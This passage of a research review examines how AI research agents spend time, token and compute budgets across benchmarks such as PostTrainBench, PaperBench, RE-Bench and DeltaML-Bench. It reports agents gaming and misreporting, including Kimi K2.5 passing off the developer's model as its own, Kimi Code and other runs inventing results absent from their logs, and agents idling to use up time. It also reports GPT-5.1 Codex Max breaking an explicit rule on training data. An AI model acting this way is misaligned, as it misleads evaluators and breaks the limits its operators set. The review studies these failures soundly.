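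The evidence for the clock tool is less direct because Brilliantov and colleagues never removed it alone. Removing it together with the tools for background jobs cut the medal rate to 50.6%, while removing only the job tools left it at 62.1%, so the clock probably made the difference. However, the same tool also reports hardware use, and even agents without it learned the remaining time whenever they ended a turn. The agent could also consult eight written guides, including one on timing small versions of a job before starting the full one, but they made no clear difference to its results.

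A stated time limit can change an agent's behaviour before the time runs out. When Brilliantov and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro almost identical instructions but different time limits, its results at the same point in the run differed considerably. They take this as a sign that the agent adjusts how much it explores to the time available.

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) studied budgets of tool calls instead of time. Its agents answered obscure questions by searching the web and opening pages, with up to 100 calls for each tool. A plain agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro made only about 14 searches per question and answered 12.6% correctly on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions. Showing the agent how many calls it had used and had left after every tool response raised its accuracy to 14.6%. With this information and only 10 calls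 per tool, the agent still answered 12.8% correctly, at about two thirds of the plain agent's cost.

Liu and colleagues then built BATS, which also makes the agent plan around the remaining calls and check each answer it proposes. BATS reached 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed the check, and 24.6% when it kept making new attempts until the budget ran out. The display therefore accounts for about 2 of the 12 points gained, and continuing after an answer passed the check accounts for about 6. A one-second search and a five-hour training job each count as one call in this kind of budget, so a research agent would also need a clock.

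Even agents that know their budget may not use it. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that were all told how many model calls they had used and had left. On the task of rebuilding programs, a GPT-5.5 agent that chose each action in a single step used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls. With a more elaborate scaffold, the agent reviewed its progress, listed possible next steps without regard to the budget, and only then weighed them against it. It used most of its calls, and its score rose from 63.7% to 71.5%. With Opus 4.8 and only 400 calls, however, the extra deliberation lowered the score from 62.7% to 56.6%.

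*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports a similar problem in conversations. Even when agents had explicit time information, their decisions about when to call a tool again often differed from people's preferences. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied could check their tokens, compute and clock at any moment, but still left much of their budgets unspent.

*AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes a cruder remedy, for an agent that runs short pilot experiments. The agent tended to submit with much of its time unused, so the designers told it the limit was 2,700 seconds when it was really 300. This discourages early stopping but misleads the agent about how large its experiments can be. The system checks the real limit only after a tool call has finished, so a long experiment can overrun it.

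### Training under time limits

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to build a sense of time into the model itself in *Timely Machine*. They first used text adventure games to show why the speed of an agent's tools matters. In one game with no added delay, a model with 8 billion parameters beat one with 32 billion at time limits of 50 to 120 seconds because it could take more turns. When each action took about 50 seconds, the larger model did best in all four games. Agents that train models usually face similarly slow actions, since a training job takes far longer than the thinking before it, so an extra minute of planning adds little to the total time.

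Ma and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned it on worked examples, many of which came from a larger model solving problems with a timer, and followed this with reinforcement learning under time limits. For an attempt that takes time t under a limit T, the reward is

- 0 if the attempt is late
- f if it is in time but wrong
- f + r + λ sin(πt/2T) if it is in time and right

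Here f is a fixed reward for finishing in time and in the correct format, r is the reward for accuracy, and λ sets the size of a bonus for using the available time. Using half the available time earns 71% of the bonus and using nine tenths earns 99%, so the model gains little by risking the last few seconds. The bonus depends on elapsed time rather than work done, so a model could earn it by waiting, much as Astra did when it slept.

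The gains were clearest on reasoning problems, with the time limit set at three quarters of the time the task took when unlimited. On competition mathematics, the share of answers that arrived in time rose from 30% to 53%, and accuracy rose from 27% to 33%. Fine-tuning alone had brought the on-time share to 47%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no time limit, left it at 33%, so training that rewards only correct answers may weaken a model's ability to judge time.

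The trained model also scored far higher on the text games, but all four test games were among its training games, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity. Its average accuracy also rose on four small machine-learning tasks, including from 32% to 94% on a leaf-classification task. The fine-tuning data included half a million data-science examples, which may explain much of that gain. More time made little difference on these tasks because the first few rounds of code largely determined the result. The time limits allowed only about one to five rounds of writing and running code, far fewer than an agent could complete in ten hours.

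## Stopping too early, too late or on time

An agent should stop and submit its work when nothing it could do with the remaining budget is likely to improve the result, and it should always keep enough budget in reserve to get the result graded. Runs go wrong at the end in four main ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

The most discussed stopping error is premature submission, in which an agent submits even though using its remaining budget would probably improve the result. Unused budget alone does not prove that a submission was premature. An agent that has correctly answered a science question loses nothing by submitting after a minute, but an agent training a model usually has something left to try.

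An agent can also exhaust one budget while others remain. GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of money for tokens with nearly 100 hours left. Judged by elapsed time alone, it seems to have submitted too early. But it needed to spend more slowly, and telling it to keep working would not have helped because it couldn't pay for another step.

Other agents stop too late to grade or write up their results. According to a note on its leaderboard, PostTrainBench gives an agent that submits no model the untrained model's score, so an agent that is a few minutes late can lose everything it gained from training. Suppose the agent in the imagined ten-hour run has a model that scores 48% and time for one last job that might raise the score to 53%. If the job overwrites the saved model and the time limit cuts it off halfway, the agent falls back to the 20% baseline. The job is then worth starting only if its chance p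 of finishing satisfies 53p + 20(1 − p) > 48, which means p must be above about 85%. If the agent leaves the 48% model in the submission folder and trains elsewhere, an unfinished job won't lower its score, so it can start the job however small p is.

Finally, an agent can finish its work and then wait for its time to run out, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did with a sleep command in the AgentTime tests. Waiting doesn't harm the result, but it makes hours used a poor measure of effort.

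Some runs also end by accident. Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, can run a training job in the background, and an agent may write its last message expecting the job to continue. In PostTrainBench, the job stops when the session ends, so Rank and colleagues instructed agents to finish every process before their last message. Without this instruction, some agents would have appeared to give up when they had only misunderstood the scaffold.

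### How long agents worked on PostTrainBench

PostTrainBench is useful for studying premature submission because it gives agents a budget of ten hours. Each agent faces 28 tasks, one for every pairing of four small models with seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, coding, function calling, creative writing and health advice. Agents receive instructions to maximize performance in at most ten hours, along with the name of a script that shows the time remaining. The overall score is a weighted average that gives more weight to tests on which the developers' own trained versions of the models improved less.

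Most agents stopped well before the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two to three hours. GPT-5.2, whose score of 21.4% was among the three highest in the original paper, also left time unused. Opus 4.5 checked the timer regularly and worked for 9 hours and 20 minutes in the run described earlier. Many Qwen3 Max runs ended without a valid model after 30 minutes to three hours, and its average score of 7.4% was no better than the untrained models' 7.5%.

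Rank and colleagues timed two OpenAI models more precisely while varying their reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

| Agent | Reasoning effort | Average time used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Medium | 53 min | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | High | 1 h 39 min | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Low | 3 h 45 min | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Medium | 4 h 3 min | 19.7% |
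| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | High | 5 h 29 min | 17.2% |

Within each scaffold, agents that worked longer tended to score higher, and Rank and colleagues suggest that getting agents to use all their time could raise scores further. But longer runs did not always score higher. At high effort, GPT-5.3 Codex slightly outscored GPT-5.1 Codex Max in less than a third of the time. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 2.5 points lower at high effort than at medium, despite working 86 minutes longer. Rank and colleagues attribute this drop to the extra text, which forced the scaffold to summarise the history more often, but the drop is no larger than the usual variation between repeats of the medium setting.

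Rank and colleagues also varied the time limit. Agents scored about 10% to 12% with one hour. Scores rose steadily with longer limits, but Opus 4.5 levelled off at around five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. The researchers abandoned a 20-hour test because they learned little from it, as agents often stopped well before the tenth hour.

These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, but newer ones still differ widely in how much they use, as the RSIGym results showed.

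### Why longer runs need not cause higher scores

Agents that work longer may score higher for several reasons other than the extra time, so short runs would not necessarily have scored higher had they continued. One possible reason is that the runs come from different models. A model that is better at training other models may also be better at thinking of things to try, so it both scores higher and works longer. Making a weaker model work for ten hours would not give it those ideas.

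Comparing runs by the same model removes that problem, but a run's progress still affects its length. An agent whose first job succeeds can see what to improve next, while one whose scripts keep crashing may give up. In that case the good result causes the long run. The effect can also go the other way if an agent that finds a strong recipe early stops while a struggling one keeps working. The correlation would then understate how much extra time helps.

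Extra hours can also do harm. In one PostTrainBench run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after about two and a half hours that the rules forbade it to generate training data with OpenAI's models. Around hour seven, after several more hours of failed training, it used them anyway, probably because the rule had dropped out of its context. After repeated failures, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model as its own. PostTrainBench gives the untrained model's score to runs caught making this kind of substitution, so an agent that keeps going after failures can end up with a lower score than if it had stopped.

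The comparison of time limits is better evidence, because Rank and colleagues set the limits, so stronger agents could not choose longer ones. It shows that a longer limit helped, at least up to five hours for Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.1 Codex Max used only about four of its ten hours on average, so raising the limit from five hours to ten can have made no direct difference to many of its runs. The improvement presumably came from the runs that went past five hours, or from agents that planned more ambitiously because they had more time.

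A direct test would be to save an agent's submission when it tries to stop, make the same run continue, and grade both versions. The difference between the grades would measure the value of the extra time. Several researchers have made agents continue, but none of their experiments quite follows this design.

### Making an agent continue

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) provides the earliest detailed comparison. Its agents had to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with one GPU and at most 12 hours for each. A language model graded the attempts against checklists with 8,316 items in all. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early, saying either that the replication was complete or that it could not solve a problem it had met.

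Starace and colleagues then removed the option to finish early and rewrote the prompts to encourage the agent to work in small steps. Each model's average score, as a percentage of the checklist, changed as follows.

| Model | Free to stop | Unable to stop, with new prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 | +5.9 |
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 | +11.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 | −4.9 |

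Two things changed at once, so we can't tell from the table how much of o1's improvement came from the extra time. Sonnet seldom finished early, so the new rule made little difference to it, and its loss of five points probably came from the prompts. Starace and colleagues think the prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and that Sonnet might have beaten o1 if they had removed the option to stop and changed nothing else.

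They also ran o1 for 36 hours, but tripling the time raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. For four of the papers, they graded copies of its work saved after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours and compared them with attempts by people with, or studying for, a doctorate in machine learning. o1 was ahead at first, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. The people started slowly and overtook it after 24 hours.

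If the other papers followed the same pattern, o1's 11-point gain cannot have come mainly from hours two to twelve. Much of it must have come from working differently in the first hour, or from not quitting during it. Researchers have since treated the plateau as a reason to save money. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) gave both versions of the agent only one hour, on a reduced form of PaperBench that grades code without running it. That was reasonable for those models, but the plateau was seen in o1 and may not apply to models that can keep improving their work for longer.

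PostTrainBench has used a simpler method since April 2026. Its leaderboard lists "reprompted" versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, in which someone manually told the agent to continue each time it stopped before the ten hours were up. GPT-5.5 also has an ordinary entry at the same reasoning effort, so the difference between its two scores is an estimate of how much using the remaining hours improves the result. The estimate is imperfect because a message telling the agent to continue also implies that its work is not good enough, and the standard instructions tell the agent to expect no contact with a user.

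Reprompting also complicates the rankings. Claude Opus 4.7 took first place on 24 April, five days before the reprompted GPT-5.5 joined the list. When an agent is reprompted, a person has decided for it that the work is unfinished, which gives it an unfair advantage over agents that must judge for themselves when to stop. In the version of the paper presented at the ICML conference in 2026, Rank and colleagues reported 27.9% for the best agent, against 51.1% for the developers' own trained versions, so an agent with hours left still had much room to improve its result.

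Continuing helped more clearly for BATS, the web-search agent described earlier, which gained about six points by making new attempts after an answer had passed its check. Each attempt used few resources and started from scratch. An agent that has trained a model for five hours is more likely to build on what it has, in which case the benefit of continuing depends on whether it still has good ideas.

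### Six days on an unpublished question

In the examples so far, an agent could measure its progress against a score or a published paper. The agents in the six-day runs described earlier, which Kirgis and colleagues call shadow evaluations, had neither. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers graded the agents' answers as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same problems.

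One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and their colleagues, was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by adjusting the model's weights. The other, from a group including Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, was how to build an alarm that goes off when new data make TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data, less accurate. The original authors helped set budgets they thought were enough for a substantial answer.

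Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had $3,000 for tokens, a GPU credit, and full use of a virtual machine and the web. It could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a reviewing subagent, which received only the finished paper. The original deadline was 120 hours, and Kirgis and colleagues later extended it by 24 hours.

Because agents in trial runs had settled on an approach too soon, Kirgis and colleagues barred the agents from starting to write during the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The rule did not solve the problem. The agent working on personality traits planned to spend 42 hours comparing three methods but ended its exploration after five. It had quickly tested the first method, got some basic positive results and ignored the other two. An early test then failed to support its planned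 headline finding, and the agent turned to documenting a negative result.

The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly based on small experiments with artificial data. More than 100 hours remained before the original deadline, but it never tried a fundamentally different approach. Instead, it argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist, and committed to that finding 40 hours earlier than planned.

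Both agents worked almost to the deadline, but they stopped exploring early and spent most of the remaining days checking, reviewing and rewriting. *Transect* (2026), a method for breaking down long agent transcripts, analysed one transcript from this study. Self-review took 7.8 million of the 14.5 million tokens of new work and writing up took 2.9 million, so about three quarters of the effort went into assessing and presenting results. One transcript isn't enough to establish that this is typical, but it shows why the time of submission may be a poor guide to when an agent stopped looking for an answer.

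The TabPFN agent used about 40% of its token budget, and the other agent used just over a third. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people. An agent can read and revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but these two did not plan their work with that speed in mind.

The PaperBench agents often stopped early, saying they had finished. These agents had plenty of evidence that their work was unfinished, since the subagent never recommended accepting a paper in fifteen rounds of review. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One declared its project complete shortly after another rejection, with seven hours left before the deadline.

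The human graders were even harsher, giving the paper on personality traits a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Nguyen called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no signal could work after trying a few without success. Both graders thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and close to their own, but the agents gave up on them with most of their money unspent.

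### Would more time have helped?

Kirgis and colleagues count the unspent budgets as a failure, but they expect that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same central flaws. They doubt that even several more weeks would have led the agents to a positive result. The graders complained about which experiments the agents chose and how the agents reasoned from them, rather than about how few experiments they ran.

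Both agents had submitted drafts listing what they would do with more time, so Kirgis and colleagues gave them another 24 hours. The agent studying personality traits spent nine hours testing a new method on three GPUs. The method failed decisively, and the agent recorded another negative result. The TabPFN agent ended with another "weak reject" from its own reviewer. Neither agent used the extra day well, although by then both had spent most of a week committed to their conclusions.

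The two criticisms are compatible, because the value of unused budget depends on what the agent would do with it. A researcher with 100 hours left could have found a better dataset or started again with a different idea, and by that standard the TabPFN agent stopped far too early. But if the agent would only have added more caveats, the expected gain from continuing was close to zero. In that case, someone running such an agent should change how it responds to failure before giving it more time.

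A rerun of the TabPFN question supports this. Kirgis and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, inside a loop. Whenever the agent stopped with budget left, a second copy of the model reviewed the draft and the loop restarted the agent with the review. This prevented premature submission, but the agent used up its token budget in about two of the six days.

Sol spent most of that money trying hypotheses. By the time it began a larger test of its chosen solution, it had used most of its tokens and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It spent that on a couple of drafts and submitted a paper with badly formatted figures and no appendices. Opus 4.8 had explored too briefly and then revised at length, while Sol explored for longer and had too little left for everything else. Sol did find a real dataset, which the earlier agents had mostly failed to do, but its paper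 made no new contribution either.

This evidence comes from only five runs on two questions, and two of the runs were trials with the model's reasoning turned off. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions themselves, so they may have been hard on a different approach. However, the AI reviewers, which had not worked on the questions, raised many of the same complaints. A fault also made OpenClaw reset the session 14 times in the TabPFN run and 5 times in the other, losing some context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the two papers had similar weaknesses.

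A more serious objection about stopping is that the agents had to hand in a paper, so an agent without a positive result had to write up a negative one. A person free to report that the question was still open might have kept looking. The requirement to submit a paper explains why the TabPFN agent ended with a negative one, but not why it committed to that after 14 hours instead of 100.

Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. They have released what they can of the logs and reviews for others to check.

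### Time and quality in ResearchArena

A larger collection of papers allows a rough comparison between agents that stop at different times. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents each write three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 papers in all. The agents used a scaffold called ResearchArena, which gave them little guidance as they chose an idea, ran experiments and wrote the paper. An automated reviewer scored each paper from 0 to 10 based on the text alone. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code and logs.

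| Agent | Average time | Score from text alone | Score with code and logs | Papers with results that did not match the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 13.0 h | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 6.8 h | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.1 h | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

All three spent most of their time on experiments and almost none on revising their work. Zhang and colleagues connect Kimi Code's high rate of invented results with its short runs, in which it did not use all the compute it had for experiments. An agent that invents results for experiments it never ran has also submitted too early, but a reader cannot tell this from the paper alone because it looks complete.

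Time is only part of the explanation. Codex worked for about half as long as Claude Code, yet its results matched its logs far more often, and the two scored almost the same once reviewers could see the code. Codex managed this partly by attempting less. It described many of its papers as pilot or feasibility studies, and their experiments were often too small to support firm conclusions. None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference.

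Zhang and colleagues also argue that compute was not the bottleneck. To test whether better hardware would lead to better papers, they repeated the eight topics that need a GPU, using an H100 instead of the slower A6000 from the main experiments. Their conclusion agrees with that of Kirgis and colleagues, but it is about the hardware available to the agents, not how long they chose to work. A faster GPU helps only if the agent keeps using it. If Kimi Code stops after four hours on either machine, the comparison can't show what it would have produced in thirteen hours.

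## One long run or many short ones

A ten-hour budget allows one ten-hour run or five independent two-hour runs, of which only the highest-scoring is kept. Researchers call the second approach best-of-k, where k is the number of runs. If an agent tends to stop after two hours anyway, repeating the run may be the easiest way to use the rest of the budget.

The evaluator usually chooses between one long run and many short ones by setting the maximum length of a run and the number of runs. A scaffold can also determine this by starting a new attempt whenever the last one ends, or by starting many attempts and stopping the weakest early, as in Gupta and colleagues' simulations. An agent can do something similar within a single run by setting its work aside and starting again with a different idea.

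An agent that restarts itself remembers what went wrong, which may help it avoid repeating a mistake but may also tie it to its earlier assumptions. Separate runs share nothing, so each has to read the instructions, find data and get the code working again. If this takes 20 minutes, sixteen half-hour runs spend 5 hours and 20 minutes of their combined eight hours on it, while one eight-hour run spends 20 minutes. But someone with sixteen GPUs can finish all the short runs in half an hour.

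### The arithmetic of best-of-k

If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a half-hour run succeeds with probability 0.1. Sixteen independent runs take eight hours in total, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.81. A single eight-hour run is better only if it succeeds more than 81% of the time. Four two-hour runs are better than the sixteen short ones only if each has a success rate above 34%.

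To beat m short runs that each succeed with probability p, a single run m times as long has to succeed with probability greater than 1 − (1 − p)^m. When p is small, this is close to m × p, so quadrupling the length of a run is worthwhile if it more than quadruples the chance of success. A longer run is most likely to do this on tasks that need a minimum amount of work. If no training job shorter than three hours can reach the target, sixteen half-hour runs will all fail.

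Most research tasks are scored rather than marked pass or fail, so the benefit of repeating a run depends on how much the scores vary. An agent that gets the same score every time gains nothing from repeats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 4 runs then averages 55.1%, the best of 16 averages 58.8% and the best of 64 averages 61.7%. Each quadrupling of the budget adds less than the one before.

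### Shared blind spots and unreliable scorers

The 81% figure assumes that every run has an independent 10% chance of success. Suppose instead that an agent succeeds 20% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the other half, because it makes the same mistake in every run. A single run still succeeds 10% of the time on average, but sixteen runs solve only 49% of the tasks. If the agent always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, sixteen runs solve no more tasks than one.

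Using different models, instructions or starting ideas may make runs less likely to share a blind spot. Some evidence suggests that variety also helps within a run. *FML-bench* (2025), a set of eight machine-learning research problems, measures how varied an agent's code changes are, and more variety often went with larger improvements. This correlation doesn't show that variety caused the improvements, since better agents may just have more ideas.

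Best-of-k also needs a way to identify the best run. Suppose sixteen runs have true scores that average 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, but the agent measures them on a small set of problems, which adds a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. With perfect measurement, the agent would select a run with a true score of 53.5% on average. With the noisy measurement, the run it selects has a measured score of 57.9% on average but a true score of only 51.6%, so most of that run's apparent lead is measurement error.

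A pass-or-fail check can mislead in the same way. If runs succeed 10% of the time and the check wrongly accepts 5% of failures, sixteen runs produce on average 1.6 real successes and 0.7 false ones, so nearly a third of the accepted results are wrong. Cheating makes this worse, because a run that fakes a high score is the one most likely to be chosen.

Sometimes the agent has no score to choose by. The startup Synthetic Sciences tests this situation with FrontierML, one of two benchmarks of that name from the autumn of 2026. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), agents have 12 hours per problem and no direct access to the grading criteria, so they have to devise their own measures of progress. None of the five models tested reached the high-performance level on any of the 25 problems.

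### RE-Bench

RE-Bench is the best-known comparison of how agents and people use extra time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, released it in 2024 and published it in 2025. The benchmark has seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making a GPU program run faster. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts, and tested agents based on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview on the same tasks.

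With two hours per task, the best agent scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agent. The experts' 32-hour score is the best of four eight-hour attempts, and the agents' is the best of many shorter runs. Four attempts by different people probably vary more than repeated runs of one model, so this variety may explain part of the experts' lead at 32 hours, but it can't explain their narrow lead at eight hours.

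The best way to divide the time depended on the agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with half-hour runs (64 in 32 hours), while o1-preview did best with two-hour runs (16 in 32 hours). The two agents also used different scaffolds. o1-preview's, AIDE, keeps a tree of earlier solutions and builds on the promising ones, which may have helped o1-preview make use of the longer runs.

Newer models have come close to passing the benchmark's tasks every time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's published logs, lists how often each model passed a fixed mark on the seven tasks. The rate was 1% for o1-preview, 9% for the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. At 97%, a second run can add very little. These rates can't be compared with the original scores, which also gave credit for partial progress and for beating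 the mark, so they don't show how Opus 4.6 would compare with the experts at 32 hours.

### Four six-hour runs or two twelve-hour runs

In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) compared two ways of dividing 24 hours per task. Their benchmark has 48 tasks, each built from a published machine-learning paper with its code and data. The agent has one H100 and must beat the paper's reported result. They tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each with two scaffolds. Modular is a standard design adapted from METR's. ARG, which the researchers designed, explores a tree of solutions and can backtrack.

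| Agent | Success per run, 4 × 6 h | Success per run, 2 × 12 h | Average time used, 4 × 6 h | Average time used, 2 × 12 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ARG | 33.9% | 49.0% | 2.4 h | 3.4 h |
| GPT-5, Modular | 9.4% | 15.6% | 4.2 h | 6.2 h |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 30.2% | 19.8% | 1.7 h | 0.8 h |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Modular | 24.5% | 22.9% | 1.2 h | 1.6 h |

For GPT-5 with ARG, a twelve-hour run was much more likely to succeed than a six-hour run. But four six-hour runs solved slightly more tasks at least once, 62.5% against 56.2%, a difference of three tasks out of 48. The longer limit is therefore better for someone who can make only one run, though someone who can keep the best of several might do slightly better with the shorter one.

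The simple formula predicts that four independent runs with a 33.9% chance each would solve 81% of tasks at least once, and that two with a 49.0% chance each would solve 74%. Both figures are about 18 points higher than what GPT-5 achieved, because tasks differ in difficulty and the agent solved some repeatedly and others never.

The two allocations allowed the same total time, but GPT-5 with ARG used an average of 9.6 hours per task across its four shorter runs and 6.8 across its two longer ones. The longer runs therefore came close to matching the shorter ones' coverage in less time. It's unclear why a higher limit would help an agent that used less than half of the lower one on average. Some runs may have needed more than six hours, or the agent may have planned differently under the higher limit. Claude Sonnet 4 with ARG worked for less time under the higher limit and succeeded less often.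 Moukpe and colleagues point out that the length and number of runs changed together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a longer run.

Cheating also matters for best-of-k. Their checks flagged a third of Claude's six-hour runs with the Modular scaffold, and 48% of its twelve-hour runs, for problems such as made-up results, so keeping only the highest-scoring Modular run risks choosing a fake result. The checks found no such problems with ARG.

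### The UK AI Security Institute's larger token budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than most published tests allow. The models were released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made five attempts at every task without feedback, and five more in which it learned whether each answer was correct. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the scaffold summarised older text when the transcript grew too long.

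The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget went from the top of the usual range to the new limit. Budgets increased by very different amounts, so the last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New limit | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
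| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the limit. The gain was only 1.3 points, but the budget grew by only about a third, and the rate of improvement was close to that on FrontierMath. On HealthBench, by contrast, 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is less certain than the others because it comes from only 12 problems.

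McFadyen and colleagues also used the recorded attempts to compare one long attempt with several shorter ones at the same total cost. Splitting the budget helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model only has to write an answer. It helped least on the other three, where the agent works in an environment that keeps its files and earlier changes. Machine-learning research is more like the second group because an agent builds on its earlier code, data and trained models, but none of these benchmarks tests it directly.

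All of these results depend on having some way to pick out the right answer, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model could not tell which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 points without it.

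AISI's tests of hacking skills show why some budgets shouldn't be split. One test, a simulated attack on a network called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Ten runs of 10 million tokens each would presumably all have failed, although one run of 100 million might have succeeded. Across its hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. If research tasks follow the same pattern, the shortest useful run will get longer as people give agents larger projects.

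### Spending more money on FrontierML

The other FrontierML, from Induction Labs, tests whether agents can use more money. It has 21 tasks, including training language models and building systems that process images or sound. The agent works for up to 12 hours on a computer without a GPU and has $10, $50 or $200 to spend on compute and data. It sees only a few validation examples, and the grader tests its final system on a large hidden set.

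EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models as Tests Expose Monitoring Gaps* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 45.4 on the smallest budget to 52.4 on the middle one and 58.8 on the largest. That is about 3 points per doubling of the budget, with no sign of levelling off. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro's score rose only from 25.5 to 29.6 between $10 and $200, or about 1 point per doubling. An agent apparently needs some skill before extra money helps much.

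*Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) also gives results for a human researcher, who scored 56 with $10 and 66.1 with $200. Opus 5.5 scored lower at both budgets but gained more from the extra money, 13.4 points against 10.1. On RE-Bench, human experts gained more than AI agents from extra time. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because money for compute and data is a different resource from working time, and the human researcher started from a higher score and may have had less room to improve.

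### The dispute over plateaus

Researchers disagree about why an agent's score levels off partway through a run. One view is that agents are poor at long projects because they make quick progress with the first approach that works, then fail to step back and plan something better. Starace and colleagues interpreted o1's plateau on PaperBench this way. The RE-Bench results also fit this view, since human experts benefited more than agents from additional hours. An agent that can only make use of 32 hours by starting again 64 times isn't using the time as a researcher would.

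Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, argues that many tests give agents too little labour. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, he defines adequate labour as enough tokens for performance to level off or, for those who care about cost, enough that the agent costs more than a person would for the same task. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, each task would probably take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars, while each agent run costs at most a few dollars. On PaperBench, people had four times as long as the agents. Becker also cites PostTrainBench, where agents often quit with hours left.

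METR's experience with RE-Bench influenced this view. Becker and his colleagues expected the agents' scores to stop rising as they added more runs, but the scores kept rising. Becker accepts that scores within a single run usually level off, but he argues that a scaffold could make a series of short, independent attempts and submit the best one, which would turn the gains from best-of-k into gains from one longer run.

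That answer works on RE-Bench because the agent can usually see its score as it works. It is weaker where the score is noisy or hidden, and a scaffold that keeps restarting can't complete a task that needs one long piece of work. The returns also diminish, as in the bell-curve example. Someone replying to Becker's post argues that best-of-k should give logarithmic returns at best, so each doubling of the budget adds no more than the last. Becker himself writes that METR does not yet know the limits of using more tokens. He expects more tokens to help most on large software projects that divide into parts and on experiments that benefit from trying many options that each take few resources.

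The two sides agree on much of the evidence, and their disagreement is partly about what to count as the agent. Single runs are the right test of whether a model can manage a long project, but a test of what a company could achieve with the model should allow restarts, provided the company would have a reliable way to choose among the results. Cost comparisons should include GPUs as well as tokens, since repeated runs use both.

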